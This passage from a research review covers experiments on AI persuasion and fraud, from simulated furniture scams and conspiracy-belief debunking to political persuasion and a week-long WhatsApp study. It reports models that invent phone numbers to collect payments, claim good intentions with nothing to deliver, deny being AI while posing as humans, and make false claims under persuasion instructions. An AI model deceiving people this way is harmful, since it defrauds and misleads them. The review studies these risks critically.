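| Credulous | An account to pay into | 89% |
| Progressive | Also a delivery date within a day or two, and terms that do not change | 87% |
| Cautious | Also something that lowers the risk, such as paying half on delivery | 92% |
| Guarded | An account to pay into, and a sign that the seller is a real person whom the buyer could find again | 21% |

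The cautious buyer dislikes paying before anything arrives, which is a doubt about the request. Sellers almost always overcame it by offering to take half the fee now and half on delivery. This offer is only partial reassurance, because it reduces the buyer's possible loss from $70 to $35 but gives no new evidence that the furniture will come. The 92% does not show that a split payment persuades cautious people, because the models were mostly following Squire's instructions. The buyer's instructions listed a split payment as something that would put the buyer at ease, and the seller's listed it as the fallback if a buyer hesitated.

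The guarded buyer is a better test of how models handle doubt, because this buyer doubts the speaker and a smaller payment does not help. The seller's instructions included no name or phone number, so the models had to find their own answer to that doubt. Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, made up a phone number in 16 of its 30 conversations with this buyer and collected a payment each time. DeepSeek's model did the same in eight. Interpersonal deception theory predicts tailored replies like these.

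The buyer could not call the number because both sides' instructions ruled out phone calls. The guarded buyer asked for the right kind of evidence but accepted it without checking it.

In 85 of their 90 conversations with the guarded buyer, Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and GPT agreed to take no money until the furniture arrived. That removes the risk the buyer objected to, whoever the seller is. Nvidia's Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen mostly held to their terms, and the buyer walked away from Nemotron in 26 of 30 conversations and from Qwen in 17 of 30.

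When buyers expressed doubt, the seller sometimes changed its behaviour in their favour. Meta's Muse Spark stopped selling and warned the cautious buyer in 16 of 30 conversations. It collected payment from 47% of cautious buyers, compared with 83% of progressive ones, who expressed less concern.

Squire also examined the sellers' reasoning, the text that some models write before they reply. In 472 conversations, the possibility of a scam came up in the reasoning or the messages, and the buyer still paid in 133 of them. In one, Claude Sonnet wrote in its reasoning that the arrangement was legitimate and "I do intend to deliver", although there was no furniture to deliver. Squire concludes that models in such cases judged their own honesty instead of the buyer's risk. This is a practical reason to define deception by the false belief it causes, since a model can write that it has good intentions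 while taking the money.

The GPT model in Squire's study took part in all 120 of its conversations, whereas the GPT models that Yuan and colleagues screened had refused immediately. This contrast shows that a refusal in one simulation does not reliably predict a refusal in another. It does not show that GPT models have become less cautious, because the two studies used different versions, instructions and frauds.

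### Personality and repeated pressure

*Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) varied the target's personality, whereas Squire varied what would satisfy the target. The study simulated 900 malicious LinkedIn conversations and 450 harmless ones for comparison. The attacker posed as a recruiter, a journalist or someone offering academic funding and tried to obtain personal details, financial information or intellectual property. Each target's instructions described a high or low level of one of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

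Two people and a model rated each malicious conversation on a three-point scale. An attack was highly successful if the target gave away sensitive information. It was partially successful if the target disclosed nothing sensitive but seemed to believe the attacker and remained open to further contact. It was unsuccessful if the target resisted. The middle category is useful because it separates trust from compliance, and a slow fraud has to win trust first. Attacks on disagreeable targets were often partially successful, because these targets held back information at first but still came to trust the attacker.

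Attacks on highly agreeable targets tended to be highly successful. So did attacks on highly conscientious targets, especially when the attacker offered funding and seemed to represent an official body. Kumarage and colleagues note that both results are consistent with earlier research on people, which they take as support for the simulation. They also used the conversations to test a scam detector.

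That support is weak because the instructions described an agreeable target as someone who always wants to help others and often puts their needs first. A model that then hands over what a stranger asks for has followed its instructions, which reveals little about agreeable people. The result for conscientiousness is less circular, but Kumarage and colleagues cite studies that link low conscientiousness to falling for phishing and others that link high conscientiousness to obeying apparent authority, so either result would have matched some earlier research.

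Fraudsters also repeat and strengthen their requests. *Fraud-R1* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests how models respond to this, using 8,564 fraud samples that cover impersonation, phishing, fake jobs, fraudulent services and online relationships. It has a basic set and a "level-up" set, which reworks the basic samples by fixed rules to expose a model to several rounds of inducement. The model responds either as an assistant or while playing a role. The test can detect when a model recognises a fraud at first but gives in later, which a single-message test would miss.

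### Scoring persuasion and resistance

Most of these studies count outcomes and leave the definition of resistance informal. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, wrote one down. They start with a true statement that has a subject $s$, a relation $r$ and an object $o$, such as "Eugen Roth worked in the city of Munich". The persuader model $M_p$ writes a message in favour of a false object $o^*$, here Paris. The listener model $M_r$ reads the message and completes the statement. Persuasion and resistance are then

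$$\mathcal{P}(M_p) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,r,o)}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big(M_r(M_p(s,r,o^*),s,r)=o^*\big)\Big], \qquad \mathcal{R}(M_r) = 1-\mathcal{P}(M_p)$$

The function $\mathbb{1}$ equals one if the listener answers "Paris" and zero otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all the statements. If a listener gives the false answer for 783 of the 1,919 statements in the test, persuasion is 40.8% and resistance is 59.2%.

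The second formula counts every listener that isn't persuaded as having resisted, including one that answers "Berlin" and so no longer gives the right answer. It also counts a listener as persuaded if it believed the answer was Paris from the start. Asking the question both before and after the message would catch both problems. The scores also depend on which models are paired, since a listener that resists a clumsy persuader may give in to a better one. To address this, Ju and colleagues tested four models against each other in both roles.

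They then had each model argue with itself, using one of eleven psychological strategies or none. The strategy they call the fluency effect worked most consistently, raising the success rate for all four models, for example from 29.0% to 40.8% for Llama. Repetition raised it from 44.4% to 55.3% for Qwen but lowered it slightly for Llama, and flattery lowered it for all four. The fluency result fits the earlier point that a smooth explanation may reassure more than it should, at least when the listener is a model.

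Ju and colleagues also trained three of the models on pairs of successful and failed messages to choose better strategies. They report improvements under nearly all the strategies. That is a fair summary for Llama and Falcon, but in their figures Qwen did worse after training in eight of twelve conditions.

The listener in this test reads one message and answers without a chance to object, so the scores don't measure how a persuader handles doubt. A measure for conversations would count compliance only after the target had voiced a doubt, and would compare replies that answered the doubt, partly answered it or ignored it. Squire has published the transcripts of the furniture study, so other researchers could classify the sellers' replies this way without running a new simulation. Yuan and colleagues don't plan to release their full set of dialogues because they fear someone would use it to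 train a scammer.

### What simulated targets can show about people

The success rate was 5.4% in Yuan and colleagues' English dialogues and 73% in the conversations with Squire's sellers. The targets differed, as did the models and the frauds. Yuan and colleagues' target was an ordinary user described in a few lines. Squire's buyers, whom Squire calls "persuadable by design", had approached the seller themselves, wanted the furniture and knew what would persuade them to pay. A simulated success rate depends on the target's instructions as well as the persuader's skill.

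Using one model for both roles also makes a low success rate hard to interpret, because training a model to be wary of fraud may make it both a more reluctant scammer and a more suspicious target. Yuan and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing every scammer with every target. Sycophancy could affect all of these studies, since models sometimes abandon even correct answers when challenged.

Simulated targets make some mistakes for reasons that a human would not have. In one of Squire's conversations, Muse Spark, playing the seller, stopped selling and told the buyer not to send money before having the furniture. The buyer, also played by Muse Spark, took this warning for a prompt injection (text that an outsider plants in a conversation to override a model's instructions) and ignored it. The seller then returned to its offer, and the buyer paid. Muse buyers reasoned about warnings in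 this way in 35 conversations.

It isn't clear whether simulated targets are more or less gullible than people. They have no money to lose, and Squire's buyers were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, which may have made them more cooperative. But models are trained on a great deal of text about fraud, and they never get lonely or tired. They also talk to the scammer for only ten or twelve turns, whereas a romance-baiting scam can last for weeks. Because these differences could bias the results in either direction, there is no simple way to convert a simulated rate into a human one.

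Experiments with people have a related problem. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) tested a system that warns people during scam calls. The researchers could not ethically reproduce a real scam, so they told participants beforehand that one might occur, and they were highly suspicious from the start.

Simulations provide more reliable evidence about the persuader than about the target. Squire's transcripts show that some current models will invent a phone number when a buyer asks who they are, and this finding does not depend on whether a real buyer would believe the number. Simulations can also suggest which replies to test on people. To find out how closely simulated targets resemble human ones, researchers could send the same replies to both in a harmless task, such as the app installation that Gressel and colleagues used, and compare how often each complies after raising the same doubt.

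## Experiments on changing people's minds by argument

Researchers have tested how readily people give up a belief, which simulated targets cannot show, by having adults discuss a conspiracy theory, a political issue or a charity with a language model that argues for one side. The model does not pose as a bank or an investment adviser, so participants' doubts are mainly about the claim rather than about who is making it.

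### Answering a believer's own reasons

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published two experiments with people who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence that had convinced them. A model condensed this into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then argued against the theory in a live conversation, addressing the participant's stated reasons, and the participant rated the statement again.

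The effects were 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations and had hardly changed two months later. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) call them unusually large. Other corrections of conspiracy theories tend to have modest effects, which often shrink or vanish among highly committed believers.

The same researchers repeated the treatment in two new experiments with 2,193 American adults. Average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6 in the first and from 80.5 to 65.9 in the second. In the second experiment, belief moved by only 1.4 points in a comparison group that chatted with the model about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Most believers still believed afterwards, but among those who started above 50, 16.5% ended below it in the first experiment and 23.1% in the second.

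Many of the model's claims addressed a particular piece of evidence. One was that a rod along the top edge of the Apollo flag held it out. This explains why the flag seems to wave, which some people take as a sign that NASA faked the Moon landing. A remark about how many scientists worked on the programme would reassure them only partly, because it would leave the flag unexplained.

### Facts with and without rapport

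Participants may have changed their minds because of the facts the model presented, or because it was patient and looked for common ground. To separate these explanations, Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the conversation at a time in the first of their new experiments. The table omits two variants that changed only the measure of belief, neither of which made a clear difference.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
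|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence or reasoning differed clearly from the original. In that version, the model still told participants the theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling.

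The researchers had GPT-4o rate the strategies used in the first message of each conversation. When the model argued without evidence, its messages scored as high on rapport as the original ones but 1.9 standard deviations lower on facts and evidence. When it had to inform rather than persuade, its messages scored 1.4 standard deviations lower on rapport and about the same on facts. Belief fell by 3.8 points when the model offered rapport without evidence, and by 11.6 points when it offered evidence with much less rapport.

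The comparison favours facts, but it does not isolate the effect of acknowledging a doubt, because the rapport score also covers shared values, patience and attention to the feelings behind a belief. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, more than half of the full effect, so it could easily have missed a smaller contribution from rapport. A cleaner test would give two groups the same facts but acknowledge the doubt in the replies to only one group.

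Participants' own explanations also suggest that the facts persuaded them. Those whose belief had fallen mostly cited evidence and logic that addressed their particular claims. Those whose belief had not fallen complained of too little depth or evidence, and some thought the model was biased. People cannot always tell what changed their minds, but these complaints are what one would expect from targets who had received only partial reassurance.

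The warning had less effect than the persuasion knowledge model might suggest. People who knew that the language model was meant to change their minds moved an estimated 1.8 points less than the others, with a 95% interval from 6.1 points less to 2.5 points more. The warning may have made them somewhat more resistant, but their belief still fell by 9.1 points.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies. In "deep canvassing", the model drew out and listened to the participant's views before arguing. This worked less well than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible, which moved opinions by 8.3 points. The best strategy, concentrating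 on facts and evidence, moved them by 10.6 points. These figures are from the July 2025 preprint of the study, which *Science* later published.

The conversations lasted seven turns on average, so a model that used some of them to ask questions had fewer left for arguments. Listening seems to make the model less persuasive overall when it takes the place of facts, but the experiment does not show whether listening would help if the participant received the same facts as well.

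### How much information, and how fast

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared several other ways to make a model more persuasive.

| Change to the model or its instructions | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in the initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of similar size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
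| The same software with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Further training on earlier persuasive chats | 0.3 (not significant) |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of the plain instruction | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

In a conversation, a model that starts with no personal information about the participant can still read their objections and respond to them. The small gain of 0.4 points measures the effect of also giving the model details such as the person's age, politics and initial opinion. It therefore does not conflict with the conspiracy experiments, where the model addressed each believer's own reasons.

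The changes that most increased persuasion also tended to increase the number of factual claims in a conversation. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion between all the versions the researchers tested.

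This association doesn't prove that the claims persuaded people, because an instruction to use facts can also make a message longer or more confident. Later experiments tested the explanation by slowing a model down and shortening its messages.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. The researchers published their plans for all four in advance. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with either a model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a model or a human, so some who argued with a model may have thought it was a person.

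The human persuaders were selected for skill and had good reason to try hard. The researchers found talented amateurs by running a four-round tournament with 1,154 crowd workers and inviting roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

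| Human persuaders | Number | Average change compared with an unrelated chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the model, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the model would have written at any point. They then made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). The 4.1-point lead in the table is the model's lead over the coached debaters in their own experiment. Measured the same way, its lead over them before coaching was 6.0 points rather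 than 4.6.

The model had a large advantage in speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In one condition, the researchers therefore delayed the model's replies by about 92 seconds and aimed for an average length of 51 words. Models follow length instructions only loosely, so the researchers reset the target each day:

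$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t\,\bar{M}_t}{1-p_t}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the length requested on day $t$, $\bar{E}$ is the debaters' average length, $\bar{M}_t$ is the model's average so far, and $p_t$ is the share of the planned conversations finished. Suppose half the conversations are finished and the model has averaged 60 words. To reach an overall average of 51, the remaining messages must average $(51 - 0.5 \times 60)/0.5 = 42$ words.

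When limited to human speed and length, the model was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points.

The test is good evidence that the model's advantage came from how much it could write and how fast, but weaker evidence about the role of facts in particular. The slower model was also rated lower on rapport, though the drop was smaller than for information. Participants felt less understood by it (by 6.8 points) and enjoyed the conversation less (by 6.4 points).

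The number of claims cannot be the whole explanation either. Coaching added 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of only about 4.6 per conversation. The slowed model made more than twice as many and did no better. Each of the debaters' claims may have been more persuasive, perhaps because it was better chosen or because the debater sounded more like a person.

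The human persuaders reported relying more on rapport (stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening) than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than those in which they relied mainly on facts. However, the persuaders chose their own approach, and may have turned to listening with the people who were hardest to convince.

### Accuracy

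A model that makes more claims can also make more mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than inaccurate. But for the newer GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

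The models seem to have made false claims as a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. The next section covers experiments in which models deliberately argue for falsehoods.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as closely linked to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

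This is a problem for sceptical targets who sensibly ask for evidence. A long list of facts, like the smooth explanation in the bank example, is weak evidence if a speaker with a bad case can produce one just as quickly. A target would learn more by looking up the claim that matters most to her decision.

### People who start out opposed

People who disagreed with the model at the start generally moved further than people who agreed. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, those who initially disagreed moved by 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all participants. In the conversations the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, the figures were 26.5 and 15.9.

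The model's lead over human persuaders was also larger among opponents. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 48% of those who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

Part of this pattern comes from the scale. Someone who rates a proposal at 95 out of 100 can raise that rating by only five points, while someone who rates it at 20 can raise it by 80. The results show that people who start out opposed can be persuaded, but not that opponents are more open-minded than supporters.

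All the participants in the conspiracy experiments disagreed with the model, and even the most convinced fifth changed their ratings. Costello and colleagues found a smaller effect for beliefs that people considered very important to their worldview (9.8 points, compared with 14.7 for less important ones), though the difference could be due to chance. People also changed their ratings less if they thought the counterarguments they had heard before were weak.

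Across three experiments with 2,594 people, participants' beliefs moved by 2.1 points more for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI. People whose trust was one standard deviation below average still moved by 10.7 points. Costello and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Boissin and others in which participants who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their beliefs by a similar amount. When participants can judge an argument by its content, who makes it may matter less. A request for a bank transfer is different because it can be dangerous however good the argument sounds.

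These studies define opponents by their rating before the conversation, which is only a rough guide to scepticism. An opponent may raise no objections, and a supporter may question every figure.

### Belief during the conversation

If answering objections matters, a conversation should persuade people more than a single message. Conversations had larger estimated effects in the experiments, but the size of the advantage varied. When Costello and colleagues replaced the conversation with one message tailored to the participant's belief, the message kept an estimated 79% of the effect. The 95% interval ran from 58% to 101%, so the conversation may have added nothing. In the political study, conversations were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message in one comparison and 52% in another. Tailoring may explain the difference between the studies, because a message that already addresses someone's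 main reasons leaves less for a conversation to add.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) built PersuasionTrace, a platform for studying when people change their minds. Participants rate their belief again after every message from the persuader. The researchers collected 255 conversations in which GPT-5 argued against the participant's initial position. Most had four turns, but 106 conversations about a decision in the participant's own life, such as whether to leave a job, had two to ten.

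Moore and colleagues analysed 84 conversations about the claim that social media are making people stupid, and grouped participants whose beliefs changed in similar ways. In the first group, of 44 people, belief moved by about 4 points on average. In the second, of 40 people, it moved by about 44 points, with a large shift early on and then a partial return towards the original view.

Measurements taken only before and after would have shown an average change of about 23 points, far from either group's average. They also would not have shown that the second group had moved further before drifting back. The early shift fits the finding that one tailored message can produce most of the effect of a conversation.

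The researchers set the method to find two groups, so the result doesn't prove that there are two kinds of people. Moore and colleagues say that the method mostly separated people by how far their views moved. Asking for a rating after every message may also have influenced the answers, for example by encouraging people to stay consistent. GPT-5 had permission to lie, so these were not purely honest arguments. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether participants knew that they were talking to an AI.

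The ratings provide part of the record that truth-default theory calls for, but Moore and colleagues did not link them to particular doubts. The people who drifted back may have thought of new objections or found a later reply unsatisfying. GPT-5 was instructed both to answer concerns and to build rapport, so the study cannot compare the two.

Another model scored GPT-5's messages for their use of reasoning, emotion and the speaker's own credibility. In 32 conversations on standard debate topics, people changed their views less when the messages put more weight on credibility, and the same was true in a separate set of 750 debates from an earlier study. Appeals to credibility, including reassurance that rests on the speaker's word, may put people off, but a persuader might also turn to them when the other person is already resisting.

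Reasoning had no clear association with persuasion in either set, which fits poorly with the importance of facts in the larger studies. However, GPT-5's replies were limited to 300 characters, which left little room for evidence.

Moore and colleagues also used their data to check how well a language model can play the target. They created a persuader that only repeats, turn after turn, that the claim is true or false. It did better than most leading models against ordinary simulated targets, ranking first of six persuaders in one test and second in another. The researchers did not try it on people, but bare repetition seems very unlikely to beat argument so consistently. This is a further reason to distrust success rates from simulations with such targets.

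Their alternative target keeps an explicit network of related beliefs and updates it with a version of Bayes' rule. Each supporting argument multiplies the odds of a belief by

$$LR = 1 + f\,u$$

where $f$ reflects how forceful and relevant the argument is, and $u$ how strongly it supports the belief. If the target gives a belief a 30% chance of being true and an argument has $f = 0.5$ and $u = 0.8$, the odds rise by a factor of 1.4 and the probability becomes 37.5%. A weak argument barely changes it. Against this target, the repetitive persuader came last.

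A language model judging the conversations rated this target 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real participants and about 65 for an ordinary simulated target. But when the researchers gave the simulated targets real people's starting beliefs and compared the results, the new target's errors were barely smaller than the ordinary one's. The new target resists repetition better, but there is little evidence so far that it predicts what a particular person will believe.

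### Donations and lasting change

The same methods can serve causes most people consider good. In the fourth experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2,888 participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Before deciding, each talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, or to a model about an unrelated topic. The researchers told Claude to explain what donations achieve in practice.

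People who talked to Claude gave 21 pence more on average than the comparison group, while those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. The paper describes Claude as more than three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the 14.7 pence difference between Claude and the canvassers is well established.

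Claude gave facts about what the donation itself would do, whereas in the petition study described earlier, facts about the issue were the worst strategy for getting signatures. The two kinds of facts address different doubts, so the results don't necessarily conflict. A person may agree that children need help and still wonder whether 50 pence makes any difference. Participants also found Claude more empathetic than the canvassers, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the facts from that of the rapport.

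The researchers found no evidence that the effect on giving lasted. When they offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

Political opinions also drifted back. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contest with human persuaders, the follow-up took place between five and ten months after the conversations. By then the model's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

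The changes in belief lasted much longer in the conspiracy experiments of 2024, fading little after two months. The reason is unclear because the studies differ in their topics, participants and models. Perhaps a person who learns about the rod that held out the Apollo flag can remember it the next time the subject comes up, whereas someone who changes their mind about a government policy will soon hear new arguments against their new view.

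## Experiments in which the model deceives people

In the previous experiments, models argued for a position and participants could weigh their arguments. A person texting a new friend who is really a language model has less evidence to weigh, because she can't check most of what it tells her about itself. Researchers have studied this kind of deception in a week-long texting experiment and in Turing tests, where people know that a conversation partner may be a machine. Other researchers have had models argue for wrong answers or conspiracy theories.

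### A week of texting with a stranger

Gressel and colleagues recruited 36 volunteers from one researcher's university community and affiliated networks. Four took part only in a pilot and ten withdrew, which left 22 people from 12 countries, most of them with university degrees. The participants believed the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each texted two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day. They did not know that one partner was a language model, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the researchers had told to deny being an AI.

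The other partner worked at the university and had six hours of training in how romance scammers win trust. In the WIRED article *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, Greenberg (2026) describes this partner as an expert in romance scams, but Gressel and colleagues make no such claim. They note that the human partners lacked the months of practice that real scammers have and the desperation of people forced to do the work, so they consider the human results a conservative estimate of what a scam operation could achieve.

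Both partners followed the same broad plan for the week and kept the conversation friendly rather than romantic. Afterwards, participants rated each partner on a five-point scale. According to Greenberg, the average trust score was 3.78 for the model and 3.31 for the human. The model's lead varied across the questionnaires that made up the score.

| Measure | Example of what it asks | Model's lead (standard deviations) | p-value |
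|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Could you confide in this partner? | 0.70 | 0.004 |
| Connection | Did you feel less lonely? | 0.54 | 0.020 |
| Reliability | Would this partner keep a promise? | 0.40 | 0.076 |
| Online trust | Were you comfortable sharing personal details? | 0.39 | 0.085 |
| Overall | Average of the above | 0.64 | 0.007 |

The paper labels these effect sizes $r$, which normally means a correlation, but they match the p-values only if they are $d$, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. When $n$ people each rate both partners, the test statistic is $t = d\sqrt{n}$. For overall trust, this gives $0.637 \times \sqrt{22} \approx 2.99$ and the published p-value of 0.007. If Greenberg's averages are the overall scores, the 95% interval for the model's lead is about 0.1 to 0.8 points.

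The evidence is strongest that participants felt close to the model. One called it "a very good listener", and participants sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. The evidence that they considered it more reliable is weaker, and reliability would presumably also matter to someone deciding whether to hand over savings.

### Ten installations and four

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The compliance rate was 46% for the model and 18% for the human, or about ten people and four people. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but do not name a test or give a p-value.

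McNemar's test would suit this design. It ignores participants who installed both apps or neither, since they favoured neither partner, and asks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin tosses would. If $b$ people installed only the model's app and $c$ installed only the human's, with $b$ larger than $c$, the exact two-sided p-value is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

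One app was installed ten times and the other four times, so $b$ must be six more than $c$. The paper does not report how many people installed both apps, so the table shows every possibility.

| Installed both apps | Only the model's | Only the human's | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

The result is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the model's. That could have happened, because some people are more obliging than others, but the published figures do not show whether it did.

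The two requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the model recommended a productivity app that it claimed to have helped improve, and asked the participant to review it. Many people would do that favour for a friend but ignore a tip about a game. Greenberg reports that the researchers used different apps because two identical requests might have aroused suspicion. They could have avoided suspicion and still made a fair comparison by swapping the apps for a random half of the participants.

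The setting may have raised both compliance rates. Participants had signed up for university research, and both partners introduced themselves as part of the study team. An app suggested by a member of the study team seems safer than one suggested by a stranger who texted the wrong number. Gressel and colleagues argue that their participants were probably more digitally literate than typical scam targets, so the danger to others may be greater. This is plausible, but real targets don't have a university's approval to reassure them.

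The required daily contact also kept people talking who might otherwise have lost interest in the first days, when many real targets drop out. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge this, and they describe installing the app as a sign of trust rather than a prediction of how many people would lose money. The ten withdrawals, which the researchers attribute to a lack of time or interest, may also have inflated the rates. If all ten would have refused both requests, the rates would fall to 31% for the model and 13% for the human.

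### How participants dealt with their doubts

Some participants briefly wondered whether the model was human, usually because it seemed to know so much. One later recalled asking her chat partner whether he was using AI to write his answers, because they were so nice and caring. The model claimed to be typing between work projects, and she believed it.

This reply offered only partial reassurance. A busy person may well type between projects, but that doesn't show who or what is typing, and she had only his word for it. Her question was also narrower than her suspicion. If he had admitted to polishing his messages with AI, she could still have believed that he was a man with a job and a family.

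She wrote that she then became "really convinced" that he was a software developer who missed his parents and his favourite food. Truth-default theory would predict only that her suspicion faded, but she also seems to have treated personal details she could not check as further evidence that he was real. But she wrote this after learning the truth and may have misremembered the order of her thoughts.

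The model also made mistakes that would be hard to explain in a friend, such as forgetting a participant's name or introducing itself again. It apologised for being forgetful, and Gressel and colleagues report that participants readily accepted such excuses. People associate forgetfulness with humans, so someone who thinks that computers remember everything might even find a forgetful partner more convincing. Participants would have done better to consider how often a person forgets the name of someone they text every day.

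The study's rules prevented the most obvious independent checks. Participants could not call their partners, exchange pictures or discuss the study with anyone else until it was over. The researchers had good reasons for these rules, including participants' privacy and safety, but the rules meant that participants with doubts could do little except ask their partners. The target of a real scam could propose a video call or show the messages to a friend, though the scammer might make excuses or fake the call.

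The paper does not report how many participants had doubts, how many asked the model about them, or how many accepted each kind of excuse. Greenberg writes that only one participant *concluded* without help that their partner was an AI. The paper doesn't give that number, but it is compatible with the paper's report that nearly all those who expressed doubt decided that the partner was human. Realtid's *AI slår människor på bedrägeri*, a Swedish news report, claims that only one of the 22 *suspected* an AI, which contradicts the paper. The Swedish report leaves out the participants who suspected the model and then changed their minds, who are the most relevant to the study of sceptical targets.

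### Why 20 of 22 could identify the model afterwards

After the trust survey, the researchers told participants that one partner had been an AI and asked which one. Twenty of the 22 answered correctly, a result that guessing would produce only about once in 16,000 tries.

Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see something as obvious once we know it. That may explain why participants felt they should have noticed, but it cannot fully explain why they picked the right partner. They did not yet know the answer when they chose, so they must have had some useful information.

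One explanation is that the same clues became stronger evidence of a machine once participants knew that one partner was an AI. Bayes' rule in its odds form makes this easy to see:

$$\text{odds after the clues} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{clues} \mid \text{machine})}{P(\text{clues} \mid \text{person})}$$

Suppose that the model's odd mistakes and tireless attention were 20 times as likely to come from a machine as from a person, and that a participant initially gave a 1% chance that her partner was a machine. Both numbers are invented. These clues should raise her estimate to about 17%, so she could reasonably go on believing in the friendship. Once she knows that one of her two partners is a machine, she should start at 50%, and the same clues should raise her estimate to about 95%.

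The message that revealed the deception also contained a hint. It described the AI as "designed to build trust", and most participants had just given one partner a higher trust score than the other, so some may have chosen the partner they had trusted more. The result would be better evidence of how much participants had noticed if the researchers had said only that one partner was a machine.

The 20 correct answers suggest that a warning on the first day might have helped, but they cannot show how much, because a model might adapt to a suspicious partner and a warned participant might wrongly accuse the human.

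### Asking a model whether it is human

In a separate test, Gressel and colleagues gave the same human persona to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7. They asked each model five questions, 20 times each. Some questions asked only whether the model was an AI or a bot. Others added that deceiving people was unethical or that the questioner was uncomfortable. No model disclosed that it was an AI in any of the 300 sessions.

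If a model makes no disclosures in 20 attempts at one question, its true disclosure rate for that question could still be as high as about 14%. Because all 15 combinations of question and model gave the same result, frequent disclosure is very unlikely. However, the test measures whether models follow an instruction to pose as human, and does not show how they would answer without one.

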